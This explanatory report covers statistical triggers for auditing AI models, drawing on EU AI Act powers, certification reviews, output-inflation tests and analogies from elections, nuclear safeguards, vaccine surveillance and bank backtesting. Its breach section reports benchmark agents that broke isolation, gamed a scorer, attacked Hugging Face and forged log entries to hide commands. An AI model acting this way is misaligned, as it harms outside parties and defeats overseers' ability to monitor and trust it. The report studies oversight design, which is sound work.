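The two grounds place the burden of proof differently. To investigate systemic risk, the Office needs someone to supply a reason for suspicion, but when a company's information is insufficient, the lack of evidence is reason enough to act. Like a null hypothesis of non-compliance, the second ground prevents a company from avoiding an evaluation by saying as little as possible.

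Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is more specific. It lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. This covers everything that Charnock and colleagues call white-box access.

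The Commission can also order the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. Otherwise the company could learn the evaluators' prompts and prepare the model for them. When the Commission assesses whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

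Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets a numerical threshold for opening an evaluation, or an error rate for that decision. The regulation gives a company at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and limits the answer to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, but it describes the evidence only in words. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission can even keep a model off the market as an interim measure if the matter is urgent and there is a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning one that looks well founded at first sight.

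There are good reasons to leave the threshold open. Developers could aim to stay just below a published cutoff, any benchmark written into law would soon be out of date, and nobody could write a test in advance for every systemic risk. But with an open threshold, nobody can calculate how often the Office will evaluate a sound model or pass over a flawed one, and two officials with the same file might decide differently. The law would allow a compromise in which the Office adopts a statistical trigger as an internal working rule. The Office has to state its purpose and reasons when it requests access, and it could cite the trigger's result as one of those reasons.

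Christoph notes that companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can already expect more trust from the Commission, while non-signatories can expect more information requests. In terms of Bayes' rule, the Commission assigns non-signatories higher prior odds of a problem. This is sensible if their models do have more problems, but a company may also refuse to sign because it disagrees with the rules.

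By late November 2026 the Office had used its power to ask questions but, as far as its public statements show, had not used its power to evaluate. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of their models. The Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert and no evaluation under Article 92. The open letter that Uuk describes urges the Commission to take the remaining steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

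Staffing may determine how many evaluations follow. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. If the Office can do only a few evaluations a year, that limit will probably set its threshold in practice, as the budget of 20 deep audits does in the invented programme.

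### Reviews tied to events and to monitoring

Brundage and colleagues, in a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, propose that auditors check the faster-changing parts of a company more often. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as API behaviour, and raise an alert when a system deviates from the parameters the auditors certified.

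Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would lose some or all of its force until someone reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have versions of this arrangement.

The proposal doesn't say how large a change has to be. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed equivalent of the materiality thresholds in financial auditing, and they advise auditors not to overreact to small changes. Following that advice requires a number. Suppose the regulator in the invented programme certifies each sound model at a failure rate of 1% and sends it 500 fresh prompts a month. If the monitor raised an alert whenever the measured rate exceeded 1%, meaning 6 or more failures, about 190 of the 495 sound models (38%) would trigger one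 each month. A threshold of 13 failures would reduce that to about one false alert a month. Anyone using the shift test of Richter and colleagues has to make the same decision when setting its tolerance.

Reviews after events have a similar problem. If each of the 500 models were updated every month, the regulator would have 20 deep audits for 6,000 updates a year. It would have to define a major update, and the version number is a poor guide. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can change a product substantially by altering how several copies of a model work together, without changing the model itself. The EU's Code of Practice has criteria for deciding when one model is "similarly safe" to another, and Brundage and colleagues expect that other kinds of change will need separate criteria.

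They discuss false alarms and misses mainly when they consider which companies should face audits at all. Their definition covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so it would miss a specialised system with a dangerous ability but poor general scores. Regulators often use simpler measures, such as revenue or the computing power used in training, because companies can predict whether they qualify. But these measures go out of date. Early rules counted the computing power used in a model's initial training, and developers have since gained more from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

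Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically skilled regulators could correct such errors by granting quick exemptions. This would reduce unnecessary audits but would not lead to an audit of a dangerous company that the definition leaves out. The researchers do not estimate how common either error would be.

They also don't think developers' own safety frameworks fill the gap. These frameworks often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and make only vague claims about how well the safeguards work. An outside auditor can't verify a claim if the developer doesn't specify what result would show it to be false.

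Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The strength of that inference depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often companies with unsound models refuse divided by how often companies with sound models do. If companies with sound models refuse nearly as often, because they want to protect trade secrets, a refusal is only weak evidence of a safety problem. It can still justify withholding a certificate, since the auditor hasn't seen enough to issue one.

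### An investigation that followed a breach

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a store of software packages, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets.

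Many of these agents had tasks that no agent could complete as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. The agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the benchmark. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

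A very simple trigger might have worked here. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so a single confirmed message would have been strong evidence that something was wrong. The first one appeared on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. The agents first managed to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, almost three days after the first message.

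This is easier to see in hindsight, because somebody would have had to watch that particular store, and the relevant part of it eventually held about 20 million files and directories. The benchmark scores might have revealed less. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as success, but their messages show they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that obtained a code improperly.

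Deeper access came only after the breach, and by agreement. On 29 July OpenAI settled terms with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
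3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The investigators had previously published a list of questions that such an inquiry should cover. This one left out three of them: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The answers therefore explain one incident in detail but do not help estimate how common such behaviour is.

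The investigators had deep access in only some respects. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, worked through 1.2 million message board entries, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not prompt the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so for that model they had less than the black-box access that an ordinary audit starts with. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't prompt it either.

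OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

No law required any of this. Goyal and colleagues call the investigation the only external one, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Goyal and colleagues add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. The state's law, SB 53, covers only "critical safety incidents", a category limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking part in one.

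A confirmed breach is a trigger with almost no false alarms, because nobody needs a statistical test to know that something has gone wrong. But its sensitivity is low, because a regulator that relied on incidents alone would examine a model only after its flaw had caused harm that somebody noticed.

The investigation also shows how a deep audit can go wrong. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in the data. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. They say they revised the report significantly as a result. If they had stopped after two days, their conclusions would have depended on OpenAI's initial selection.

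Wijk and colleagues checked the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Sampling was a sensible way to check, but by the rule of three, even a perfect result on 100 messages would mean that up to about 3% could still be missing.

The records were not fully reliable. Some agents had developed a way to make the log show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out more careful forgeries, which would have been harder to spot.

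With so much text to read, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Having a second model from another developer read the transcripts would have been a useful check, like using a different scorer in a retest.

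### Automated checks on commercial services

Customers often buy access to a named model through another company's service and cannot see which model the service runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, cite earlier audits that found that services secretly substituted one model for another and that bills were off by as much as 62.8%. Another study traced 17 unofficial services to 187 academic papers and found deceptive claims about the models on offer.

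Researchers have built several tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises. An early one, *Model Equality Testing* by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The later rank-based uniformity test (RUT) ranks each answer from the service among several that the trusted copy gives to the same prompt. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. An excess of very high or very low ranks suggests that it does not.

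Chen and colleagues study a form of overcharging that identity tests do not target. Services usually charge by the token, so a provider earns more when answers are longer. The provider can run the advertised model and count every token honestly, yet add a hidden instruction that makes the model write more. The researchers tried five ways of doing this on four open models. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

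Their test relies on answers being hard to lengthen twice. The auditor sends a question, then sends it again in a separate request with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The second answer should be much longer than the first unless the provider has already inflated the first, in which case the added instruction has little effect.

Each question scores 0 if the answer's length increases by more than about 60%, 1 if it increases by less, and 2 if it doesn't increase. For example, a 100-token answer scores 0 if it grows to 250 tokens, 1 if it grows to 140, and 2 if it shrinks to 95. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores, and raises an alarm if the total is 3 or more. Using the highest scores instead of an average helps catch a provider that inflates only some of its answers. One odd answer can't raise an alarm alone, because no question can score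 more than 2.

Chen and colleagues then simulated honest services that give the model a harmless standing instruction, as many real ones do. One instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." The other told the model not to produce hateful, sexist or violent content, among other things. They compared their own test with RUT and with a simple check of whether answers had become longer than in the past. The table gives the average share of audits that ended in a false alarm:

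| Test | No instruction | "Helpful" instruction | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.02% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| RUT | 5% | 37% | 35% |
| Comparison with past lengths | 0.05% | 26% | 26% |

If the invented programme screened 495 honest services with RUT, the test would raise about 25 false alarms on average if none of them used a standing instruction, and about 183 if they all used the "helpful" one. Chen and colleagues' test does better because both of its requests go through the same instruction, so most of the instruction's effect cancels out.

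False-alarm rates differed widely between models around these averages. On Ministral-3-14B, the "helpful" instruction raised RUT's false alarms from 5% to 97%, and those of the comparison with past lengths from almost zero to 100%. On Qwen3-14B, it changed neither test's rate noticeably. A regulator that planned for the average of 37% would be far from the actual rate for both models. The test that Chen and colleagues propose also had a weakness, with 7.3% false alarms on Qwen3-32B under the "helpful" instruction.

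Whether RUT's alarms were false is debatable. The method tests for any difference from the trusted copy, and a service with an extra instruction does behave differently. The alarm is wrong only if the auditor takes it as proof of overcharging. If the provider disclosed its instruction, the auditor could give the same one to the trusted copy and remove much of the problem.

Each false-alarm rate comes from 20,000 simulated audits, all drawn from the same 300 questions and the same four models. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how a fifth model would behave, just as a scanner's clean record on closely related models provides little evidence about the next developer's models.

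Increasing the number of questions from 20 to 50 raised the detection rate, averaged over every possible share of inflated answers, from 85% to 94%. It also raised the false-alarm rate without a standing instruction from 0.02% to 0.35%, because the alarm threshold stayed at 3 while the longer audit had more chances to find a few odd answers. An auditor who lengthens the test should check whether the threshold needs to rise too.

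Chen and colleagues also tried their test on 15 commercial services that offer OpenAI's models, and it flagged 7 of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even at 7.3%, the highest false-alarm rate in their experiments, 15 honest services would produce only about one alarm on average.

A systematic error is more plausible. The four services that advertised GPT-4o mini, an older model, all scored zero. All seven alarms came from the 11 services that advertised newer models, and six of the seven had a score of exactly 3, the lowest that triggers an alarm. Perhaps newer models lengthen their answers less when a prompt encourages longer ones, in which case an honest service could set off the alarm.

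Nobody outside the services knows which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and they withheld the providers' names. An auditor could learn more by sending the same 40 requests to OpenAI's own service for each model. If a model's scores there also reached 3, the threshold would be wrong for that model. If they stayed near zero, the case against the flagged services would be much stronger.

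## Statistical triggers in elections, nuclear safeguards, vaccine monitoring and banking

Election auditors, nuclear inspectors, vaccine researchers and bank supervisors have for years used numerical triggers with published error rates. These triggers work best when their users can count something well defined, know how much the count varies by chance, and settle doubtful cases with a closer look. AI auditors can only partly do each of these.

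### Counting ballots until the evidence is strong enough

In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand to check the reported winner of an election. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the method. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), the audit ends only when the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported result or officials have counted every ballot by hand.

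The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops early when the reported winner lost. The null hypothesis is that the reported result is wrong, so the risk limit caps the chance of a miss, not of a false alarm. A false alarm only creates extra work, because the full count then confirms the correct result. Ordinary audit laws often lack this full-count stage, and *SOBA* (2011) notes that they generally have no provision that would lead to correcting a wrong outcome.

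Suppose a machine reports that Ann beat Bob by 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 5%. The BRAVO method uses Wald's test to compare a 60% share for Ann with a tie. The score starts at 1. Each ballot for Ann multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The audit stops when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. After 100 ballots with 62 for Ann, the score is about 17 and the audit continues. With 63 for Ann, the score would be about 25 and the audit would stop.

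Even if the vote was a tie, which is the hardest wrong result to catch, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If Ann has 60%, the audit takes about 150 ballots on average. For a winning margin m, the average is roughly 2 ln(1/risk limit)/m², or about 6/m² at a 5% risk limit. The audit therefore takes about 3,800 ballots for a candidate with 52%, a margin of 0.04, and about 15,000 for one with 51%. In a large election, these figures barely depend on how many people voted.

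BRAVO can waste a lot of work when the reported shares are wrong but the winner is right. If Ann won with less than about 55% of the vote, a score based on her reported 60% falls on average, and officials will probably end up counting every ballot. Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) fixes this by updating the assumed share based on the ballots already examined. It also covers comparison audits, in which officials check the machine's reading of each sampled ballot. When the machines are accurate, these audits need about 160 ballots for a four-point margin instead of 3,800.

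Under a 2019 law, Georgia officials planned to sample ballots after the 2020 election. But the presidential margin was about a quarter of a percentage point, so BRAVO would have needed roughly a million of the five million ballots. Officials counted every presidential ballot by hand instead, and *Fight to Vote* reports that the totals changed slightly.

Several other states, including Colorado and Rhode Island, have tried or adopted the method, and Georgia used it statewide again in 2024, according to the references in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026). But a run of confirmed winners is weak evidence of how often the audits would catch a wrongly reported winner. Confidence in the risk limit comes from the mathematics and a complete, trustworthy set of paper ballots.

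### What an AI auditor could borrow from elections

A risk-limiting audit doesn't have to correct for testing many claims at once. If Ann has five opponents, the auditor must show that she beat each of them. If she lost, at least one of those five claims is false, and the audit can stop early only if it wrongly accepts that claim. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many opponents she has.

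The regulator in the invented programme could likewise presume that every model has a flaw on one of its 40 tests. Suppose it ran 1,000 prompts per test and cleared a model only if the model failed no more than 20 prompts on each test. A flawed model would have about a 3% chance of passing, and adding more tests would not increase that chance. More tests would make it harder for sound models to pass, and with 40 tests about 6% of sound models, or 29 a year, would not be cleared. The regulator could run more prompts on those models before paying for a deep audit, much as election officials draw more ballots.

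However, an AI audit has no equivalent of the full hand count. An election has a fixed set of ballots, and reading all of them settles the result, but nobody can list every prompt that users might send.

The closest match to an election's ballots is a developer's log of last month's conversations. An auditor could draw conversations at random and estimate how often the model misbehaved, with the same kind of guarantee as an election audit. This would require a complete log and agreement on what counts as misbehaviour. When election auditors can't find a listed ballot, they can treat it as the worst possible vote for the reported winner. An AI auditor could likewise count every missing transcript as a failure, so that a developer would gain nothing by discarding bad ones.

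### Looking for missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Factories that process uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid can't count it item by item. They measure what goes in, what comes out and what is in stock, and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

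Because measurements are imperfect, the MUF is almost never zero, even when no material is missing. Inspectors therefore compare it with its expected measurement error, written σMUF. They treat the result as statistically significant if it is more than, for example, two or three σMUF from zero.

The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* suggests a false-alarm probability of, for example, 1%, compared with 5% or less in the 2001 edition. The amount of material worth detecting is based on physics. For plutonium, this "significant quantity" is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb.

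Whether a plant can meet these goals depends on its size. The IAEA expects the measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant to be about 1% of the material in the balance. The table assumes that the plutonium processed makes up most of the balance, that errors follow a bell curve, and that inspectors test only for a loss.

| Plutonium processed between inventories | σMUF | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss (1% false alarms) | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss (5% false alarms) |
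|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% | 99% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 37% | 64% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 1.3% | 6% |

At the largest plant, the test is barely better than chance. The IAEA acknowledges that detection is unlikely when σMUF is large, either because measurements are poor or because the plant handles a lot of material. Someone who understands the test can take material without falsifying any records, as long as the amount is small enough to be hidden by measurement error. This is called diversion into MUF. They can also adjust unverified figures, such as the plutonium content of waste, to give the MUF a convenient value.

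Taking more measurements reduces only some of the error. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for software from Sandia National Laboratories, models each measurement as the true amount multiplied by 1 + r + s. The random error r changes with every measurement, while the systematic error s stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. Suppose a plant measures 100 batches of 8 kg each. A random error of 1% per batch adds up to only about 0.8 kg, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A systematic error of 1% adds up to 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

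Inspectors also count and measure containers, to catch operators whose records are false. For a group of N containers, the IAEA chooses a sample of

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the acceptable chance of a miss and D is the number of containers a thief would have to tamper with to obtain the target amount. If 100 containers hold 2 kg each, taking 8 kg means emptying at least four. A 90% chance of picking one of those four takes 44 containers, a 50% chance takes 16, and a 20% chance takes 6. The IAEA uses these three levels as its standard settings. The true detection rate can be lower, because an instrument may fail to notice that a sampled container is short.

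The same formula shows why the invented regulator can't save money by running a random selection of its 40 tests. The flaw appears on only one test, so D is 1, and the regulator would have to run 36 tests to have a 90% chance of including that one.

### Catching a slow loss

A thief could also take a little at a time. Inspectors look for this by calculating the cumulative MUF, which is the sum of the MUF over several periods. Suppose a plant closes its books every month, each month's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, and the errors are independent. A thief removes 8 kg over a year in equal monthly amounts. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, have about a 31% chance of raising an alarm. A single test of the yearly total, with the same overall false-alarm rate of 11%, has a 63% chance. If the thief takes all 8 kg in one month, that month's test will almost certainly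 detect it, while the yearly test still has only a 63% chance.

Real monthly balances are not independent, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If an error understates the closing stock, the MUF will be too high that month and too low the next. Shoman's software includes a standard correction that removes the part of each balance that earlier balances predict. It can then apply Page's trend test to the corrected figures. This test is a form of the CUSUM method for detecting change.

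Cumulative totals also collect systematic errors, so a large total can be hard to interpret. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that, after some 25 years of operation, its Tokai reprocessing plant had about 206 kg less plutonium than its records implied. The shortfall was around 3% of the total and more than 25 significant quantities. Officials attributed it mainly to earlier overestimates, radioactive decay and plutonium lost in waste, and the IAEA found no sign of diversion.

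After an alarm, inspectors can remeasure material, question the operator and examine records. If the information a country supplies is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection with wider access, after consulting it. The agency also classes a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly, so a plant can't avoid suspicion by keeping them out. None of these steps is certain to find material that went missing years earlier.

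The MUF relies on a conservation law, since plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, decay or stay there. No such law fixes the number of harmful answers a model should give, but computing power may be easier to account for in this way. An auditor could compare the processor hours available to a developer with the hours its declared training runs and services used. A large gap might point to an undisclosed training run, which Brundage and colleagues think a months-long audit would miss. The auditor would need to know the error in those figures, though, and allowances for idle or inefficient machines could mask a good deal of undeclared computing.

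### Weekly checks on new vaccines

When millions of people receive a new vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. Researchers therefore compare the number of cases after vaccination with the number they would expect without the vaccine. In the United States, much of this work takes place in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes as a partnership set up in 1990 between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organisations. The Datalink has used weekly updated data for rapid checks since the mid-2000s, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

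For these weekly checks, the Datalink's researchers began with Wald's test, but it requires them to specify how much the vaccine might raise the risk, which they seldom know. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, instead uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. If μ cases were expected and a larger number, c, occurred, then

log of the likelihood ratio = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

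Choosing the increase after seeing the data would normally produce too many false alarms, as it did with the coin tosses described earlier. MaxSPRT uses a higher threshold to prevent this, and the threshold depends on how long the monitoring will last. For a programme that ends when the expected number of cases reaches 10, with a 5% chance of any false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to reach about 32 instead of 20.

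Suppose four cases were expected by a certain week. Ten cases give a ratio of about 24, which is too low to raise an alarm, while 11 give about 62, which is high enough. If the researchers had planned to look only once, at that point, nine cases would have been enough, but requiring two more lets them look every week.

### How the vaccine alarms turned out

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial in which Brown and colleagues applied MaxSPRT to six years of records from about eight million people. The test detected the known side effect for four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two negative controls, which are drugs that should not cause the side effect. These results are encouraging but rest on very few drugs, and two controls without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

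Datalink researchers had less success in an early test of the system on the old whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which was known to cause more seizures in children than the newer acellular version. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the newer vaccine looked worse in the test because recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, most likely as the participating organisations collected more data.

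Follow-up did not confirm most of the alarms in the programme's early years. The best-known exception was for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Further study confirmed that, among one-year-olds, it caused about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses than giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Health officials then stopped preferring the combined vaccine for the first dose. The programme can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm leads first to a study, not to the withdrawal of a vaccine.

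The 5% false-alarm rate covers chance alone. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, point out that systematic errors in the medical records may make the true rate different. More data can make this worse. If a vaccine is harmless but the real background rate is 20% higher than the researchers assumed, they will see about 1,200 cases when they expect 1,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 100 million in favor of increased risk.

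Schuemie and colleagues propose combining MaxSPRT with empirical calibration. Researchers run the same analysis on negative controls, measure how far the results differ from what chance would produce, and use that difference to adjust the test. An AI auditor could do something similar with prompts that no plausible flaw would affect. If failures rise on those prompts too, the likely cause is a faulty scorer or a wrong assumption about how often sound models fail.

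*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that most sequential tests assume that data used in an earlier check will not change. AI auditors break that assumption whenever they replace an automated judge and rescore old answers. The earlier results determined how much of the error budget remained, and they may no longer hold after rescoring.

Vaccine researchers have a clear unit to count, a diagnosed case, and can check a doubtful one against the patient's medical records, but they can only estimate the expected number of cases. An AI regulator that tracked reported incidents would be in a weaker position because people disagree about what counts as an incident, many incidents go unreported, and the expected number changes as more people use a model for new purposes. A rise in reports might reflect better reporting, as it probably did with the seizures.

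### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Regulators use such estimates to decide how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, so banks have a reason to underestimate their risk.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, set out a check on banks' models in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, a bank looks back over the past year, about 250 trading days, and counts the days on which it lost more than its model had predicted, called exceptions. An accurate model should produce two or three.

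The number of exceptions places the bank in one of three zones. At the time, regulators multiplied a bank's risk estimate by at least three to set its capital, and exceptions raised that number:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 |
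| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

The committee also published the error rates for each possible cutoff. An accurate model has 99% coverage, meaning that losses exceed its estimate on 1% of days. A model with 97% coverage has three times as many exceptions as it should. Sound and flawed models in the invented programme have the same failure rates, 1% and 3%.

| Cutoff for rejecting a model | Accurate models rejected | Models with 98% coverage accepted | Models with 97% coverage accepted | Models with 95% coverage accepted |
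|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | less than 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No row has low error rates throughout, so the Basel Committee rejected a single cutoff. The yellow zone starts at the lowest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For one of the invented programme's 500-prompt tests, the same rule would start the yellow zone at 9 failures and the red zone at 15.

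In the yellow zone, the burden of proof moves to the bank. The penalty applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by explaining each exception or presenting separate results for different parts of the business. The penalty grows with the number of exceptions because more exceptions are stronger evidence that the model is inaccurate. A model with 97% coverage is only about 1.6 times as likely as an accurate one to produce exactly five exceptions, but over 100 times as likely to produce exactly nine.

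The committee sized the penalty to bring a bank's coverage back to 99%. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If daily results follow a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its estimate by about 14% to reach 99%, which is equivalent to adding about 0.4 to the multiplier of three. The committee set the other steps partly to allow for markets in which extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies.

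### How the bank rule has worked

The calculations assume that each day's result is independent, but in markets this is often false. In a crisis, one sudden change can cause many exceptions in a few weeks. The Basel Committee foresaw this and allowed supervisors to respond differently in extraordinary circumstances. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some large banks had dozens of exceptions in a year. The count showed that their models no longer fitted the market, but only after the losses had happened.

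At other times, banks have been too cautious. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues reported in 2008 that Canada's six largest banks had 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate models would have produced about 74. The zones penalise a bank only for having too many exceptions, so a bank that wants to avoid attention can overstate its risk and accept a higher capital requirement. An AI developer could respond to a trigger similarly, by making its model refuse so many requests that it rarely fails a safety test. A regulator could discourage this by also counting refusals of harmless requests.

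Banks could also influence the count through what they included in each day's result. Fees from customers, for example, could offset a trading loss and hide an exception. The committee therefore urged banks to run the check on both their actual results and the results they would have had if their investments had stayed the same all day. An AI regulator has a similar choice between testing a model alone and testing it with the filters and instructions its users get.

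The zones still exist in a revised form. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in a version effective from January 2022, also covers backtesting for individual trading desks. Under the revised standards, banks calculate their capital with a different risk measure but still count exceptions to value at risk over 250 days. The multiplier now starts at 1.5 and rises to 2 in the red zone. Basel standards bind a bank only after its national regulator adopts them. Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA) has adopted them in *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, which calls the yellow zone amber.

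A bank's model makes a numerical prediction every day, and market movements automatically test it. AI developers rarely make predictions that precise. If a developer stated that its safeguards fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, a regulator could count failures in real use and apply zones to the total. But the count would miss harmful answers that nobody noticed, whereas a bank's accounts record every loss.

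## Calibrating a trigger and designing one from start to finish

A bank supervisor knows that an accurate model should produce an exception on 1% of days, because that rate follows from the definition of value at risk. No definition sets the rate at which a sound AI model should fail a safety test, so the invented programme assumed 1%. A real regulator could design a test in which chance alone sets the false-positive rate, or estimate the rate from models it believes to be sound.

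### Where a false-positive rate comes from

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the first sort, designed to catch models that have trained on a benchmark's questions. Before releasing the benchmark, its makers add some questions that contain an odd phrase. For each phrase, they draw one of ten answer options at random and mark it as correct, regardless of the true answer. A model that trained on the benchmark learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears. The draw has no effect on a model that didn't train on the benchmark, so its most frequent answer to the questions with a given phrase matches the drawn option with probability 1/10, even if the model favours some options over others.

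With B phrases and K answer options, the number of matches for a clean model follows the binomial distribution:

chance of at least τ matches = Σ (from i = τ to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i)

With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model makes at least three matches 3.8% of the time, at least four 0.5% of the time, and at least seven 0.00007% of the time. The auditor can choose a threshold from these figures without testing any clean models.

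Cheng and colleagues trained five open models for one pass over the doctored questions. With eight phrases in MMLU-Pro, the trained models made seven or eight matches, and the untrained models made zero or one. With only one phrase, two of the five untrained models matched it by chance.

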